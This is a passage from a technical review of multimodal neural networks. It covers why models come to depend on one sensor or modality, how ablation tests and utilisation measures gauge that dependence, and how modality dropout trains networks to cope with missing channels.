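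Each setting produced three F1 scores. The first came from a model trained and tested on both text and images. The second came from a model of the same design trained and tested on text alone, with a null input in place of the image. The third came from the first model, tested with the image missing from every example. F1 combines the share of the model's yes answers that are right with the share of true yes cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

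In 26 of the 27 settings, the model with full input scored highest, the text-only model came second, and the model whose image had been removed came last. In the other setting, full input and text only tied at 66.93, and the model without its image again came last. Removing the image lowered the score by an average of 4.74 points compared with full input, with drops ranging from 0.08 to 20.29 in individual settings. Both the smallest and largest drops came from cross-attention networks, so the design alone does not determine the size of the drop.

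The text-only model and the image-deprived model have the same design and receive the same evidence at test time, so they differ only in their training. The drop from the full-input score to the text-only score therefore estimates the unavoidable loss, and the further drop to the image-deprived model's score estimates the avoidable loss. Across the published scores, these losses average about 1.43 and 3.31 points, so roughly 70 per cent of the total loss was avoidable.

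The split can change the reading of a test completely. For one cross-attention network on the picture-and-sentence task, Sui and colleagues removed the image in one test and the text in another:

| Channel removed | Full input | Trained without the channel | Lost the channel at test time | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
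| Text | 86.64 | 68.74 | 64.48 | 17.90 | 4.26 |

The total losses are similar, 20.29 and 22.16 points, so the network would seem about equally dependent on its two channels if we used only a removal test. But most of the loss from the missing image came from training, while most of the loss from the missing text was unavoidable, since nobody can judge whether a picture supports a sentence without the sentence.

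A text-only score of 81.85 is suspiciously high for a task about pictures, and the sentences in this dataset are known to contain clues to the answer. Sui and colleagues ran controls for this and found the same order on a different test, which used multiple-choice questions about images. The full model answered 50.79 per cent correctly with all its input, the text-only model 47.17, and the full model without its image 38.94. Shuffled images, which still contain real visual material, lowered the full model's accuracy to 39.85. This is nearly as low as with no image, so the strangeness of the null input probably doesn't fully explain the drop, although a wrong image can also mislead the model.

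The average loss was 2.05 points on the memes and 9.10 on the pictures and sentences, but many of the models may have had little performance to lose on the memes. Most of the meme scores lie between 65 and 70 in all three conditions, and a model that always outputs yes has an F1 of 66.7 if half the correct answers are yes.

These are text-image models, and the missing channel was absent from every example. Physical sensors can also degrade in ways that text does not, such as fogging over or drifting out of calibration. The results are good evidence that this kind of avoidable loss is common, but the size of the loss does not apply directly to a lidar.

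### A geometric account and a repair

Sui and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and some directions in the input affect the result far more than others. The team measured the average angle between the most influential directions in each layer and those in the matching layer of the text-only model. Performance dropped more without the image in networks where this angle was larger in the layers where text and image interact. The correlation was 0.91 across the 27 settings, after the team put the different families of networks on a common scale. In the network from the table above, the angle was about 16 degrees in one interaction layer and 2 degrees in the final layer.

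The correlation is with the total loss, part of which has nothing to do with training, so it can't establish that the rotation causes the damage. The repair is a better test because it changes the rotation directly, turning the main directions of one layer in the finished model three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model. In the same network, this raised the score without the image from 66.35 to 74.41 and lowered the score with full input by only 0.11.

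The repair did almost nothing for BLIP-2, the one vision-language model tested, which gained 0.01 points on the same task. Retraining both networks from scratch, with and without images, raised the missing-image scores more, to 79.92 and 75.05, but lowered the full-input scores by 0.94 and 0.53. The repair also requires a text-only model to rotate towards. For the first network, that model scored 81.85 by itself, so a system that can detect a missing image might do better to switch to it.

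### The conditional utilisation rate

A second full training run takes a lot of compute, but researchers can learn something about dependence from a single trained network. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure for this in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* and used it to study how one channel comes to dominate in training.

Their network has two branches, one for each modality, with fusion modules that pass information between them. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the network's output is the average of the two. Let A(f₀) be the test accuracy of the branch for modality m₀ when it also receives information from m₁. To cut that supply, Wu and colleagues feed the fusion modules the average of m₁'s features over the training set, the same for every example. The branch's accuracy is then A(f₀′), and the conditional utilisation rate of m₁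 given m₀ is

u(m₁|m₀) = (A(f₀) − A(f₀′)) / A(f₀)

It is the fraction of the branch's accuracy that depends on information from the other modality. Exchanging the two modalities gives u(m₀|m₁).

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, u(depth|colour) was 0.63 and u(colour|depth) was 0.01. At those rates, a colour branch that was right 80 per cent of the time with help from depth (an invented figure) would be right about 30 per cent of the time without it, while the depth branch would lose almost nothing without colour. Wu and colleagues measure imbalance as the difference between the two rates, here 0.62. It is 0 when the network uses both modalities equally, and 1 or −1 when one branch depends entirely on the other modality and the other branch does not depend on its counterpart at all.

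A useful channel can have a low rate. If each branch has learned to do the whole job alone, both rates are near zero, which is desirable in a system with a backup. A high rate can occur because colour video is a poor source of information about gestures or because the colour branch has learned too little from it. Distinguishing between these explanations again requires a model trained on colour alone. The measure also assumes that the network's branches make separate predictions, which is not the case in many fusion models.

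### Attention weights

Networks with attention-based fusion compute a weight for each channel on every input. Using these weights to measure dependence requires no extra computation, but it may be unreliable.

*BioSync* (2026) compared attention weights with the effects of removing each channel in a model for wearable devices that combines heart-rate variability, brain signals, body movement and speech. The average attention weights were nearly equal, between 0.249 and 0.251 for each of the four channels. But the effect of removing a channel ranged from a gain of 0.002 to a loss of 0.041 in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across seven scenarios, the rank correlation between attention and removal effect ranged from −0.32 to 0.32, with a mean of 0.07.

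Attention weights can misrepresent how much this model depends on a channel, partly because a second, linear path to the output can carry the channel's information past the attention step. In attention generally, the weight multiplies a list of features, so a large weight on features close to zero adds little. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues that attention shows where a network routes its signals, not whether they decided the outcome.

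*BioSync* shows that a model can give its sensors nearly equal attention and still depend on them unequally. An engineer who sees a quarter of the weight on each of four sensors therefore still has to remove them one by one to measure how much the model depends on each. The experiment doesn't prove that attention is uninformative in every model, because the weights were so nearly equal that there was hardly a ranking to compare.

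### Equal noise in video and sound

*MER-DG* applies several of these measures to kitchen recordings. A network with one encoder for video and one for sound learned to recognise eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, in two kitchens and was tested in a third. With both channels intact, its accuracy averaged 59.09 per cent across the three possible choices of test kitchen. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost under each disturbance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

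| Disturbance to the encoder's features | In the video channel | In the sound channel |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 3.37 | 1.91 |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 7.95 | 4.36 |
| All set to zero | 20.62 | 10.94 |

In every row, damage to video reduces performance nearly twice as much as the same damage to sound, so video is the dominant modality. This comparison depends on how "the same damage" is defined, however. The noise is added to the encoded features rather than to the camera or microphone signal, and video has 2,304 features while sound has 512. The total noise in the video features is therefore about twice as large, which may account for some of the difference.

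Models trained on a single channel provide a baseline for judging how much of each loss was avoidable. The two-channel model lost 20.62 points without its video, falling to 38.47 per cent. A sound-only model reached 44.17 per cent, so about 5.7 points of that loss were avoidable and 14.9 were not. Without its sound, the two-channel model reached 48.15 per cent. A video-only model reached 59.46 per cent, slightly more than the two-channel model with both channels working, so all of the loss from missing sound was avoidable. Losing the video did more harm, but better training could recover more points when the sound was lost.

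When the researchers detached the video encoder from the two-channel model and tested it alone, it scored 56.53, about 3 points less than an encoder trained only on video. The other 8 points or so of the avoidable loss therefore came from the later stages, which combined good video features with zeros they had not learned to handle.

### What an average hides

The six losses in the table average 8.19 points, but this average is not representative of any of the complete failures. *MER-DG* also reports that its own training method, which keeps each encoder's features more varied, reduced the average loss by 15 per cent, to 6.94 points. The worst loss fell by only 5 per cent, from 20.62 to 19.64. Most of the relative improvement was on the milder faults.

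Some evaluations average away the worst case even further. *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026) summarises robustness as one mean over missing channels, added noise and reduced numerical precision, each at three levels. In the missing-channel tests, each example has a 10, 30 or 50 per cent chance of losing a channel, so on average at least half of the examples are complete. An imaginary model might score 90 normally and under noise or low precision, but 30 whenever a channel is missing. It would score 84, 72 and 60 in the three missing-channel tests and 90 in the other six, for a mean of 84. A buyer who saw only that mean could not tell that a single failed sensor lowers the score to 30.

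A benchmark's mean score also depends on how many mild tests its designers include, since each one raises the mean without making any system safer. A worst-case score like Kim and Ghosh's avoids this problem, but the spread between channels is needed to show whether a model depends on one sensor. A model that loses 20 points whichever sensor fails has a general weakness, while one that loses 20 points when the lidar fails and none when the camera fails depends on the lidar. The two models have the same worst-case loss but need different remedies.

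A worst-case score has weaknesses too. It penalises a model for unavoidable losses unless the benchmark also includes models trained without each channel for comparison. The largest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true maximum, so the tests need repeated training runs. The score also doesn't account for how often each fault occurs. An operator who knows the fault frequencies can weight the losses by them, but only if the benchmark reports the loss for each channel and fault separately.

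## Why training produces dependence on one channel

The simplest reason is that ordinary training doesn't penalise dependence on one channel. In the linear example, if no sensor fails during training, every split with g₁ + g₂ = 3 has zero loss, however uneven.

The training procedure then determines which split the model learns. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes each parameter in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that parameter changes. Once the loss stops falling, the parameters stop moving, so the model keeps whichever perfect solution it reached first. The procedure tends to reach some solutions rather than others even though nobody wrote that tendency into the loss, which researchers call implicit bias. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), this bias depends on the network's structure, even among networks that can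 only compute linear functions. In some of them, gradient descent tends to reach solutions in which most weights are zero. Such a solution could easily leave out a sensor whose information is also available elsewhere.

### Gradient descent on the linear example

The figures in this example are again invented and do not come from Kim and Ghosh. Suppose all the weights start at zero. If the camera and the lidar deliver z₃ at the same scale, the two sensors' weights on z₃ receive identical updates and stop at 1.5 each. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares formula gives the same even split.

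Now suppose the lidar delivers 3z₃, roughly as if it reported in feet and the camera in metres. The model multiplies the camera's copy by v₁ and the lidar's by v₂, so the effective weights on z₃ are g₁ = v₁ and g₂ = 3v₂. If r = 3 − g₁ − g₂ is the part of the shared weight that the model has yet to learn, gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

dv₁/dt = r and dv₂/dt = 3r

The lidar's reading is three times as large as the camera's, so its weight grows three times as fast. Each unit of that weight also contributes three times as much to the prediction, so g₂ grows nine times as fast as g₁. When r reaches zero, the lidar has 2.7 of the shared weight and the camera has 0.3.

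Losing the lidar now gives an expected squared error of 4 + 2.7² = 11.29, of which 4 is unavoidable. Losing the camera gives 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, of which 1 is unavoidable. The lidar's copy of z₃ has larger values than the camera's but contains no more information.

The lopsided model would look better in a test with mild noise. If every reading has independent noise with σ² = 0.01, its error is 0.059, compared with 0.075 for an even split, because the noise is smaller relative to the lidar's larger reading. No other split has a lower error under this noise. The same training run has therefore produced the model that best tolerates a little noise in every reading and made it heavily dependent on the lidar.

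The final split also depends on the starting weights. If the camera's weight on z₃ starts at 2 and the lidar's at 0, only 1 unit is left to learn, and the final split is 2.1 and 0.9. If someone first trains the camera alone until it supplies all of z₃, r is zero when the lidar joins, so the lidar gets none of the shared weight.

Engineers usually rescale their inputs, which would remove this cause. Deep networks can still learn faster from one channel than from another, for example because the first channel's patterns are simpler.

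### Greedy learning

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that a network comes to rely on the channel it learns from fastest and then learns little from the others. They call this the greedy learner hypothesis.

Wu and colleagues' gesture network, which has one branch for colour video and one for depth, shows how this could happen. The colour branch can reduce its loss by learning better features from the video or by taking more information from the depth branch through the fusion modules. If depth is easier to learn from, the colour branch learns to use the depth information first. This lowers the loss, which leaves less pressure to learn from the video. Wu and colleagues trained each network until it classified every training example correctly.

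To test whether networks consistently favoured one channel or did so by chance, Wu and colleagues trained them with different random starting weights and learning rates. They trained 60 on gestures, 27 on objects photographed from the front and the back, and 80 on pairs of coloured and grey images of digits. The difference between the two channels' utilisation rates averaged about 0.4 for gestures, 0.1 for objects and 0.3 for digits. When both inputs were copies of the same channel, the differences were spread evenly around zero. Networks therefore consistently favoured one input only when the channels differed, although a single network could favour one of two identical inputs by chance.

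They also measured how fast each part of a network was learning, using the size of its updates relative to the size of its weights. The imbalance in speed had much the same distribution as the imbalance in use. Because this is only a correlation, they then intervened in training. When the speeds diverged too far, their "guided" algorithm ran five training steps in which the slower channel's branch received a recent average from the fusion modules instead of current information, so the branch had to learn from its own input. A "random" version ran such steps for either branch at random times.

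The table shows the percentage of test examples that each network classified correctly with both inputs working:

| Training | Digits | Objects | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network with one channel | 99.14 | 89.34 | 77.59 |
| Ordinary joint training | 45.26 | 90.09 | 79.81 |
| Random rebalancing | 74.07 | 91.36 | 79.88 |
| Guided rebalancing | 91.01 | 91.37 | 80.22 |

The digits were coloured so that colour was a strong clue to a digit's identity in training but a poor one at test time. With ordinary joint training, the network learned to rely on colour, even though the grey image alone is enough for 99 per cent accuracy. Guided rebalancing recovered most of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the network could have learned from the grey images.

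The gesture results are less convincing because the improvement of 0.41 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. Guided rebalancing reduced the average imbalance only from 0.4 to 0.3, while the random version reduced it to about 0.1 without noticeably improving accuracy. So a more balanced network is not necessarily more accurate when all its inputs work. These accuracy figures don't show whether it copes better with a dead sensor.

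In the object networks, stronger L1 regularisation went with greater imbalance. This common training technique adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them to zero. The linear example suggests why it favours one channel. With the lidar's copy of z₃ three times as large, the penalty is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for an even split, 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 for the split from gradient descent, and only 1 for taking everything from the lidar. However, Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer also penalises large weights, and it made their car detector more robust. That penalty applies only where the layer mixes feature maps, so the effect probably depends on which weights are penalised.

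### Competition from the first steps

Chance plays a part as well as speed, as the networks that favoured one of two identical inputs show. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, traced this to the random weights with which training starts. They proved their results for a simplified late-fusion network with one layer of neurons per modality, which adds the layers' outputs together. Every class has a characteristic feature in each modality. That feature is usually enough to identify the class, but it is too faint in a small fraction of examples, μ₁ for the first modality and μ₂ for the second.

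A neuron detects a feature if its weights overlap with it. The weights start as small random numbers, so all the overlaps are small, but the best neuron in one modality will happen to overlap slightly more than the best neuron in the other. If Γ is the best overlap in a modality, each early training step increases it by roughly

η A Γ^(q−1)

Here η is the training step size, A stays roughly constant, and q, which is at least 3, describes how weakly the neurons respond to small inputs. With q = 3, growth is proportional to the square of Γ, so a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose the two overlaps start at 0.010 and 0.009 and grow at a rate of Γ². When the first reaches 1, the second is only about 0.08. The network can then fit the training examples using the first modality alone, and it learns almost nothing more from the second until training has nearly finished.

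A network is more likely to depend on the modality with the stronger feature, but there is some chance it will depend on one with a much weaker feature. Modalities also compete separately for each class, so a car's network might recognise cyclists mainly from the camera and lorries mainly from the lidar. Another training run on the same data might reverse this. If so, engineers who retrain a model would need to measure its dependence on each sensor again.

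Huang and colleagues compare joint training with training on one modality. Both kinds of network make no errors on the training data. On new data, a single-modality network's error is about μ₁ or μ₂, the fraction of examples in which its modality's feature is faint. The joint network's error is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins. If μ₁ is 2 per cent, μ₂ is 6 per cent and each modality is equally likely to win, the joint network is wrong 4 per cent of the time. A network trained on only the first modality is wrong 2 per cent of the time, despite having less information.

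One of their guarantees is weaker than they make it sound. They prove that the losing modality's encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and describe this as almost random guessing. But random guessing would have an error of 1 − 1/K. A network that missed one class completely and got the others right would have an error of 1/K.

The experiment classified items from images and text. The encoders from the joint network did worse alone than encoders trained separately, and the image encoder scored zero on some classes, including "fabric" and "business". These results fit the theory, but they don't show that random starting weights were the cause.

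*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes more of the problem to the layers that combine the channels. A neuron in these layers can respond to unrelated features from different modalities, which entangles their information. Networks also tend towards simple solutions that represent their inputs along few independent directions, which leaves less room to keep the modalities apart. Training the neglected channel's encoder to imitate the surviving one helped prevent the collapse by separating and denoising the features.

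### The single-modality phase

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, can go through an initial phase of training in which they use only one modality. A 2024 mathematical analysis calculated the length of this phase and showed that it is longer when the network combines the modalities in a later layer.

Suppose the linear example has an extra layer, so that each reading passes through two weights in a row, and all the weights start at 0.1. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight on the same path, so a path that contributes little also learns slowly. With the lidar's copy of z₃ three times as large as before, the camera ends up with about 0.05 of the shared weight, instead of 0.3. Losing the lidar then gives an error of 12.73.

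The extra layer also delays learning from the information that only the camera can provide. When the one-layer model has learned 90 per cent of the shared weight, it has learned 21 per cent of the weight on colour. The two-layer model has learned only 2 per cent at the same point, so for a while it behaves almost as if it had no camera.

In this example the model eventually learns to use colour. The 2024 analysis found that the bias can become permanent if the phase is long and the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Such a network can fit the training examples, including their random errors, through one modality before it has learned much from the other, and the remaining loss is then too small to drive much further learning. The analysis extends to nonlinear networks only in some settings, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the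 effect in a car's detector.

### Head starts

Early training can have lasting effects even when the channels are equally informative. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used stereo and multiview images, in which every source is the same kind of picture, to exclude differences in speed and content. Its networks still had critical periods, early stages of training whose effects persisted. The paper concludes that pre-training a network on one modality and adding others afterwards produces features that miss information available only from the modalities in combination, and it recommends training on all of them from the start.

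*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) found that some separate training can help. The researchers trained an audio classifier and a visual classifier separately for different lengths of time, then paired them to give 25 starting points for joint training. For each pair, they estimated the synergy, the information about the answer that only the two channels together provide. Synergy was highest after an intermediate amount of separate training, and they use that peak to decide when to begin joint training.

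The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the linear example, a moderate head start for the camera offsets the lidar's faster learning, but a complete head start leaves the lidar with none of the shared weight. The best amount of separate training probably depends on which channel would otherwise learn more slowly.

Models that combine language and images often start with a language component that has already learned from huge amounts of text. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* that this makes the models rely too much on text. They also blame the greater density of information in text, and training objectives that use language as the reference for everything else.

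Their experiment is only weak support for these causes. They tested two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL on illustrated questions with four possible answers. The smaller one answered 48.32 per cent correctly with the text and the image, 34.91 per cent with a white image, and 28.73 per cent with the image but no question. The last score is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but no training could teach a model to answer a question it never receives. Using a white image lowered the larger model's score by 17.63 points and the smaller model's by 13.41. If a stronger language part made a model ignore its images, one might expect the larger model's score to fall less.

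### Slowing down the dominant channel

One remedy for a channel that learns too fast is to slow it down during training. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, OGM, in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*. OGM compares how strongly each channel's part of the output supports the correct answers, and makes smaller updates to the encoder of the channel that is ahead. The full version, OGM-GE, also adds random noise, which should keep the slowdown from harming performance on new data. Peng and colleagues reported considerable improvements over common fusion methods on several tasks.

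In the one-layer linear example, shrinking the lidar's updates to a ninth of their size gives an even split. Losing the lidar then gives an error of 6.25 instead of 11.29, and the error on clean data still falls to zero if training continues long enough. But the smaller updates also slow learning about depth, which only the lidar can provide. When ordinary training has brought the weight on depth to 1.98 of the required 2, the slowed model has reached only 0.80, and stopping there would leave an error of about 1.44 on clean data.

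In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) tested whether such methods help in practice. They trained networks to predict a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face, using MOSI and MOSEI, two collections of video clips in which people express opinions. Besides OGM and OGM-GE, they tested three other methods: AGM, which adjusts updates according to each channel's estimated contribution; PMR, which changes the loss to help weaker channels; and ReconBoost, which trains the encoders in turn. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each method and averaged each result over five runs.

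The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary joint training. For the last row, Kaffeza and colleagues trained each network's encoders separately before training the whole network together.

| Method | Voice and face, MOSI | Voice and face, MOSEI | Words and face, MOSI | Words and face, MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGM | −1.63 | +0.12 | +0.69 | +0.16 |
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
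| AGM | −1.20 | +0.16 | +0.26 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.59 | +0.44 | +0.79 |
| Separate training first | −3.47 | 0.00 | +1.37 | +1.23 |

None of the methods was reliably better than ordinary training, and the improvements were small and depended on other choices. ReconBoost's gain of 0.79 points became a loss of 0.09 when the researchers switched from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, to plain stochastic gradient descent. Separate training did best when the words were available, but not with only voice and face on the MOSI dataset.

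Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly treat how fast a network fits a channel as a measure of how useful that channel is. In one of their tests on artificial data, a hidden switch determined which of two channels held the answer, and each channel contained half of the code for the switch. Either channel alone was close to useless, with accuracies of 49 and 54 per cent, but a network with both reached 88 per cent. OGM lowered this to 76 per cent. The two channels had the same training loss, so the loss could not show that the network needed both.

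In another task, one channel was fast to learn. OGM-GE slowed learning from that channel even when it was also useful at test time, and accuracy fell from 99.2 to 97.4 per cent. OGM-GE also slowed learning from the channel when it was useful only in training. This was appropriate, but accuracy stayed at 10.1 per cent.

That last result doesn't seem to hold for rebalancing in general, because Wu and colleagues' guided method raised accuracy from 45 to 91 per cent on digits with a similarly misleading shortcut. Their method temporarily stops a branch from receiving information from the other channel, so the branch has to learn from its own input. OGM-GE only makes the dominant channel's updates smaller, so that channel may still fit the training data alone.

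Kaffeza and colleagues also cite the 2024 analysis of deep linear networks as showing that gradient rebalancing cannot fully correct the bias. The main part of that analysis doesn't test rebalancing, but it does suggest that a correction would need to come early, before the network has fitted the training data through one channel. On MOSEI, applying OGM throughout training instead of only in the first five epochs (passes through the data) made almost no difference.

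Their comparison is convincing about accuracy when every channel works, but it doesn't measure what happens when one fails. In the linear example, rebalancing leaves the final accuracy on clean data unchanged but removes almost half of the error from losing the lidar. A method that appears to have no benefit in the table above might therefore still make a model less dependent on one sensor, but finding out would require ablation tests.

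### When it is right to rely on one sensor

If a sensor is better than the others and never fails, a model should rely on it. In Kaffeza and colleagues' work, for example, slowing down a useful fast channel made the model worse. In their sentiment data, words are more informative than the voice or the face, so a network that relies mostly on words has not necessarily learned badly.

The linear example shows how often a sensor must fail before a balanced model is worth having. Suppose the lidar again delivers 3z₃ and every reading has noise with σ² = 0.01. While the lidar works, the lopsided model, which depends on it, has an error of 0.059, compared with 0.075 for the even split. When the lidar is dead, the lopsided model's error is higher than the even split's by about 5. The even split therefore has the lower average error only if the lidar is dead for more than about one hour in 300.

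An average may be the wrong criterion for a car, however, because it can give one very large error that might cause a crash the same weight as many tiny errors that might have no consequences. Kim and Ghosh's worst-case loss would favour a more balanced model no matter how rare the failures were.

The better sensor can also change from one input to the next. Kaffeza and colleagues kept their trained encoders fixed and varied only each channel's weight in the final decision. The best single set of weights for all the MOSI clips distinguished positive from negative opinions with 79.88 per cent accuracy. Choosing the weights separately for each clip raised this to 88.57 per cent. The second figure is an upper limit, because they chose the weights using the correct answers, which a working system would not have, but it suggests that a fixed preference for one channel can reduce accuracy even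 when no sensor has failed.

Whether dependence on one channel is a fault therefore varies with the conditions in which the system will work. A model that relies on lidar may suit a warehouse where the lidar is always clean and a spare is at hand, but be unsuitable for a road with mud and snow. If the training data contain no sensor failures, ordinary training produces the same model for both.

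## Modality dropout

Modality dropout simulates sensor failures during training by removing whole channels at random, without changing the correct answers or the loss function. If a network takes nearly all its information from lidar, its loss is high on every example without lidar data, so training moves it towards using the other sensors.

### The algorithm

For each training example, the procedure is:

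1. Draw a mask m with one entry per channel, where 1 means keep and 0 means drop.
2. Replace each dropped channel with zeros, or with a learned vector that stands for a missing input. This can happen at the raw input or after the encoder.
3. Run the network on the masked input and compute the usual loss.
4. Update the parameters, normally after a whole batch of examples.

Training then minimises an average over masks:

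J(θ) = Σₘ P(m) · E[L(f(m ⊙ x; θ), y)]

Here f is the network with parameters θ, P(m) is the probability of drawing mask m, m ⊙ x is the input with its dropped channels replaced, and E is the average over the training examples. In ordinary training, the mask that keeps everything has probability 1. With n channels, 2ⁿ − 1 masks keep at least one channel, which is 3 masks for two channels and 127 for seven. Computing the loss for every mask at every step would soon require a lot of computation as n grows, but drawing one mask at random from P(m) gives the right average over many steps.

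J weights the loss under each mask by that mask's probability, so a rare failure contributes little unless its loss is very large. Kim and Ghosh's worst-case loss does not depend on these probabilities, but it requires comparing the sources at each noisy step.

### Gestures and racing cars

In 2011, Ngiam and co-authors used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, to find correlations between sound and video in recordings of spoken letters and digits. *ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) cites that work in support of training each channel separately before joining them, and then adds random channel removal.

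Neverova and colleagues' network recognised 20 Italian conversational gestures from depth and greyscale video of the hands, upper-body pose and, in one version, sound. It came first in a 2014 competition with 17 teams. The researchers feared that joining very different signals too early would teach the network false correlations, so they first trained each channel alone. They then joined the channels but held the connections between them at zero, so that the network averaged the separate predictions. Finally, they let those connections change and began dropping channels, each with its own probability.

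Ordinary dropout drops each unit in a layer independently. If an encoder produces 512 features and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance that all are dropped at once is 1 in 2⁵¹². In practice, the network is therefore never trained without that encoder's modality.

For a network with one layer, Neverova and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the loss under channel dropout:

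E_drop ≈ p · E_full − c · Σ (wᵢxᵢ)(wⱼxⱼ)

E_full is the loss with every channel present, p is the probability of keeping a channel, c is a positive factor, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs from different channels. If two such inputs tend to rise and fall together, the extra term lowers the loss when their weights have the same sign. For unrelated inputs, the term averages out. Ordinary dropout instead adds the sum of the squares (wᵢxᵢ)², which pushes every weight towards zero whether or not another channel carries the same information. The two methods worked best together in the experiments.

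Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, used modality dropout to train policies, which are learned rules that turn sensor readings into actions. The policies learned by trial and error to drive a simulated racing car, with no obstacles or other cars, using a camera, a laser range finder and physical readings such as speed and position. They called their version Sensor Dropout and left out the separate training of each channel, because a policy that learns by trial and error generates its own training data, so a camera-only policy might learn from different situations than a laser-only one.

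Dropping each of three sensors independently with probability one half would leave one example in eight with no input. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their method, Sensor Dropout, by drawing from the seven combinations that keep at least one sensor. They also scaled the remaining features by the ratio of total to remaining features, to keep the sums in later layers at a similar size. An additional loss penalised the policy for choosing different actions with different sets of sensors. With one of their two learning algorithms, the variance in steering across these sets was 0.1177 without dropout, 0.0819 with Sensor Dropout, and 0.0135 with Sensor Dropout and the additional loss together.

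Their best-known result is that noise lowered the score by 9.8 per cent with Sensor Dropout and by 51.7 per cent without it. But the second figure comes from three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose among them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. The tests that blocked sensors give better evidence. Policies trained without dropout or with ordinary dropout scored much lower without the camera, which supplied 87.9 per cent of the joint features. A policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive with both the camera and the laser blocked.

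### Dropout in the linear example

The linear example shows both the effect of modality dropout and its drawback. The target is again z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃, where the camera supplies colour (z₁), the lidar supplies depth (z₂), and both supply z₃. A third of the training examples are complete, a third lack the camera and a third lack the lidar, and zeros replace the missing readings. The results for this example come from arithmetic on invented numbers, not from a published experiment.

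The weights on colour and depth stay at 1 and 2, because nothing can replace either reading. For the shared part, training minimises

⅓ [(3 − g₁ − g₂)² + (3 − g₂)² + (3 − g₁)²]

The three squares are the squared errors in z₃ with both sensors, without the camera and without the lidar. The first is zero when the two weights add up to 3, but the other two are both zero only when each weight is 3. The best compromise is g₁ = g₂ = 2, which makes every square equal to 1.

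| Training | Both sensors work | Camera missing | Lidar missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout, lidar-dependent (0.3 and 2.7) | 0 | 1.09 | 11.29 |
| No dropout, even split (1.5 and 1.5) | 0 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Ordinary dropout of single readings | 2.25 | 6 | 8.25 |
| Modality dropout (2 and 2) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Modality dropout with rescaling | 0.8 | 1.16 | 4.04 |
| Model that knows which sensor is missing | 0 | 1 | 4 |

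Compared with an even split, modality dropout lowers the error by 1.25 whichever sensor is missing but raises it from 0 to 1 when both work. When both work, the prediction contains 4z₃ instead of 3z₃, because each sensor has extra weight to compensate for the other being missing. More training would not remove this error, because these are already the best fixed weights for that mixture of examples.

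Ordinary dropout, which here drops each reading with probability 1/2 and, as usual, doubles those that remain, moves the weights in the opposite direction. It lowers both weights on z₃ to 1 and halves the weights on colour and depth, so the errors are higher than with modality dropout in every column.

Modality dropout also removes the cause of dependence described earlier, which is that every split adding up to 3 has zero loss. If each sensor is missing from even 1 per cent of the examples, there is a single best solution, with weights of about 1.51 each and a clean error of 0.0002. This holds even if the lidar delivers 3z₃ and its weight is therefore learned faster at first. At such a low dropout rate, however, training would take a long time to reach this solution from an uneven split, because the pull towards balance is proportional to the rate.

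### Marking what is missing

The clean error in the example comes from using the same weights when both sensors work and when either one is missing. If the input indicates which sensor is missing, the model can put the full weight of 3 on the other one, and split it evenly when both work.

Adding a "camera missing" signal to the inputs of a linear model would not achieve this. The signal would only shift the prediction by a constant, which doesn't help because z₃ is positive as often as it is negative. Replacing the zeros with a learned vector has the same problem. The signal has to change the weight on the other sensor's reading, which a deep network can do through its nonlinear layers or attention.

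Liu and colleagues' rescaling is a crude way to change those weights. In the example, each sensor supplies two of the four readings, so when one sensor is lost, the rescaling doubles the other's readings. A weight of 1.5 on z₃ then acts as 3, as needed. But the doubling also applies to colour and depth, which need no correction, so the trained weights are a compromise, at 0.6 and 1.2. This gives the errors of 0.8, 1.16 and 4.04 in the table. In the racing simulator, the camera supplies 87.9 per cent of the features, so losing it would multiply the remaining ones by about 8.3.

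*Solution to the 10th ABAW Expression Recognition Challenge* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises facial expressions from video and sound, with a switch for missing video built into the network. If a stretch of video contains no visual features, for example because the person has left the picture, the network sets the output of the attention from sound to video to zero, and the sound features pass through that step almost unchanged.

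All these methods need something to detect the failure first. In their tests with blocked sensors, Liu and colleagues assumed that the system had already detected it. Without that detection, a frozen camera that still delivers plausible images would keep its normal weight.

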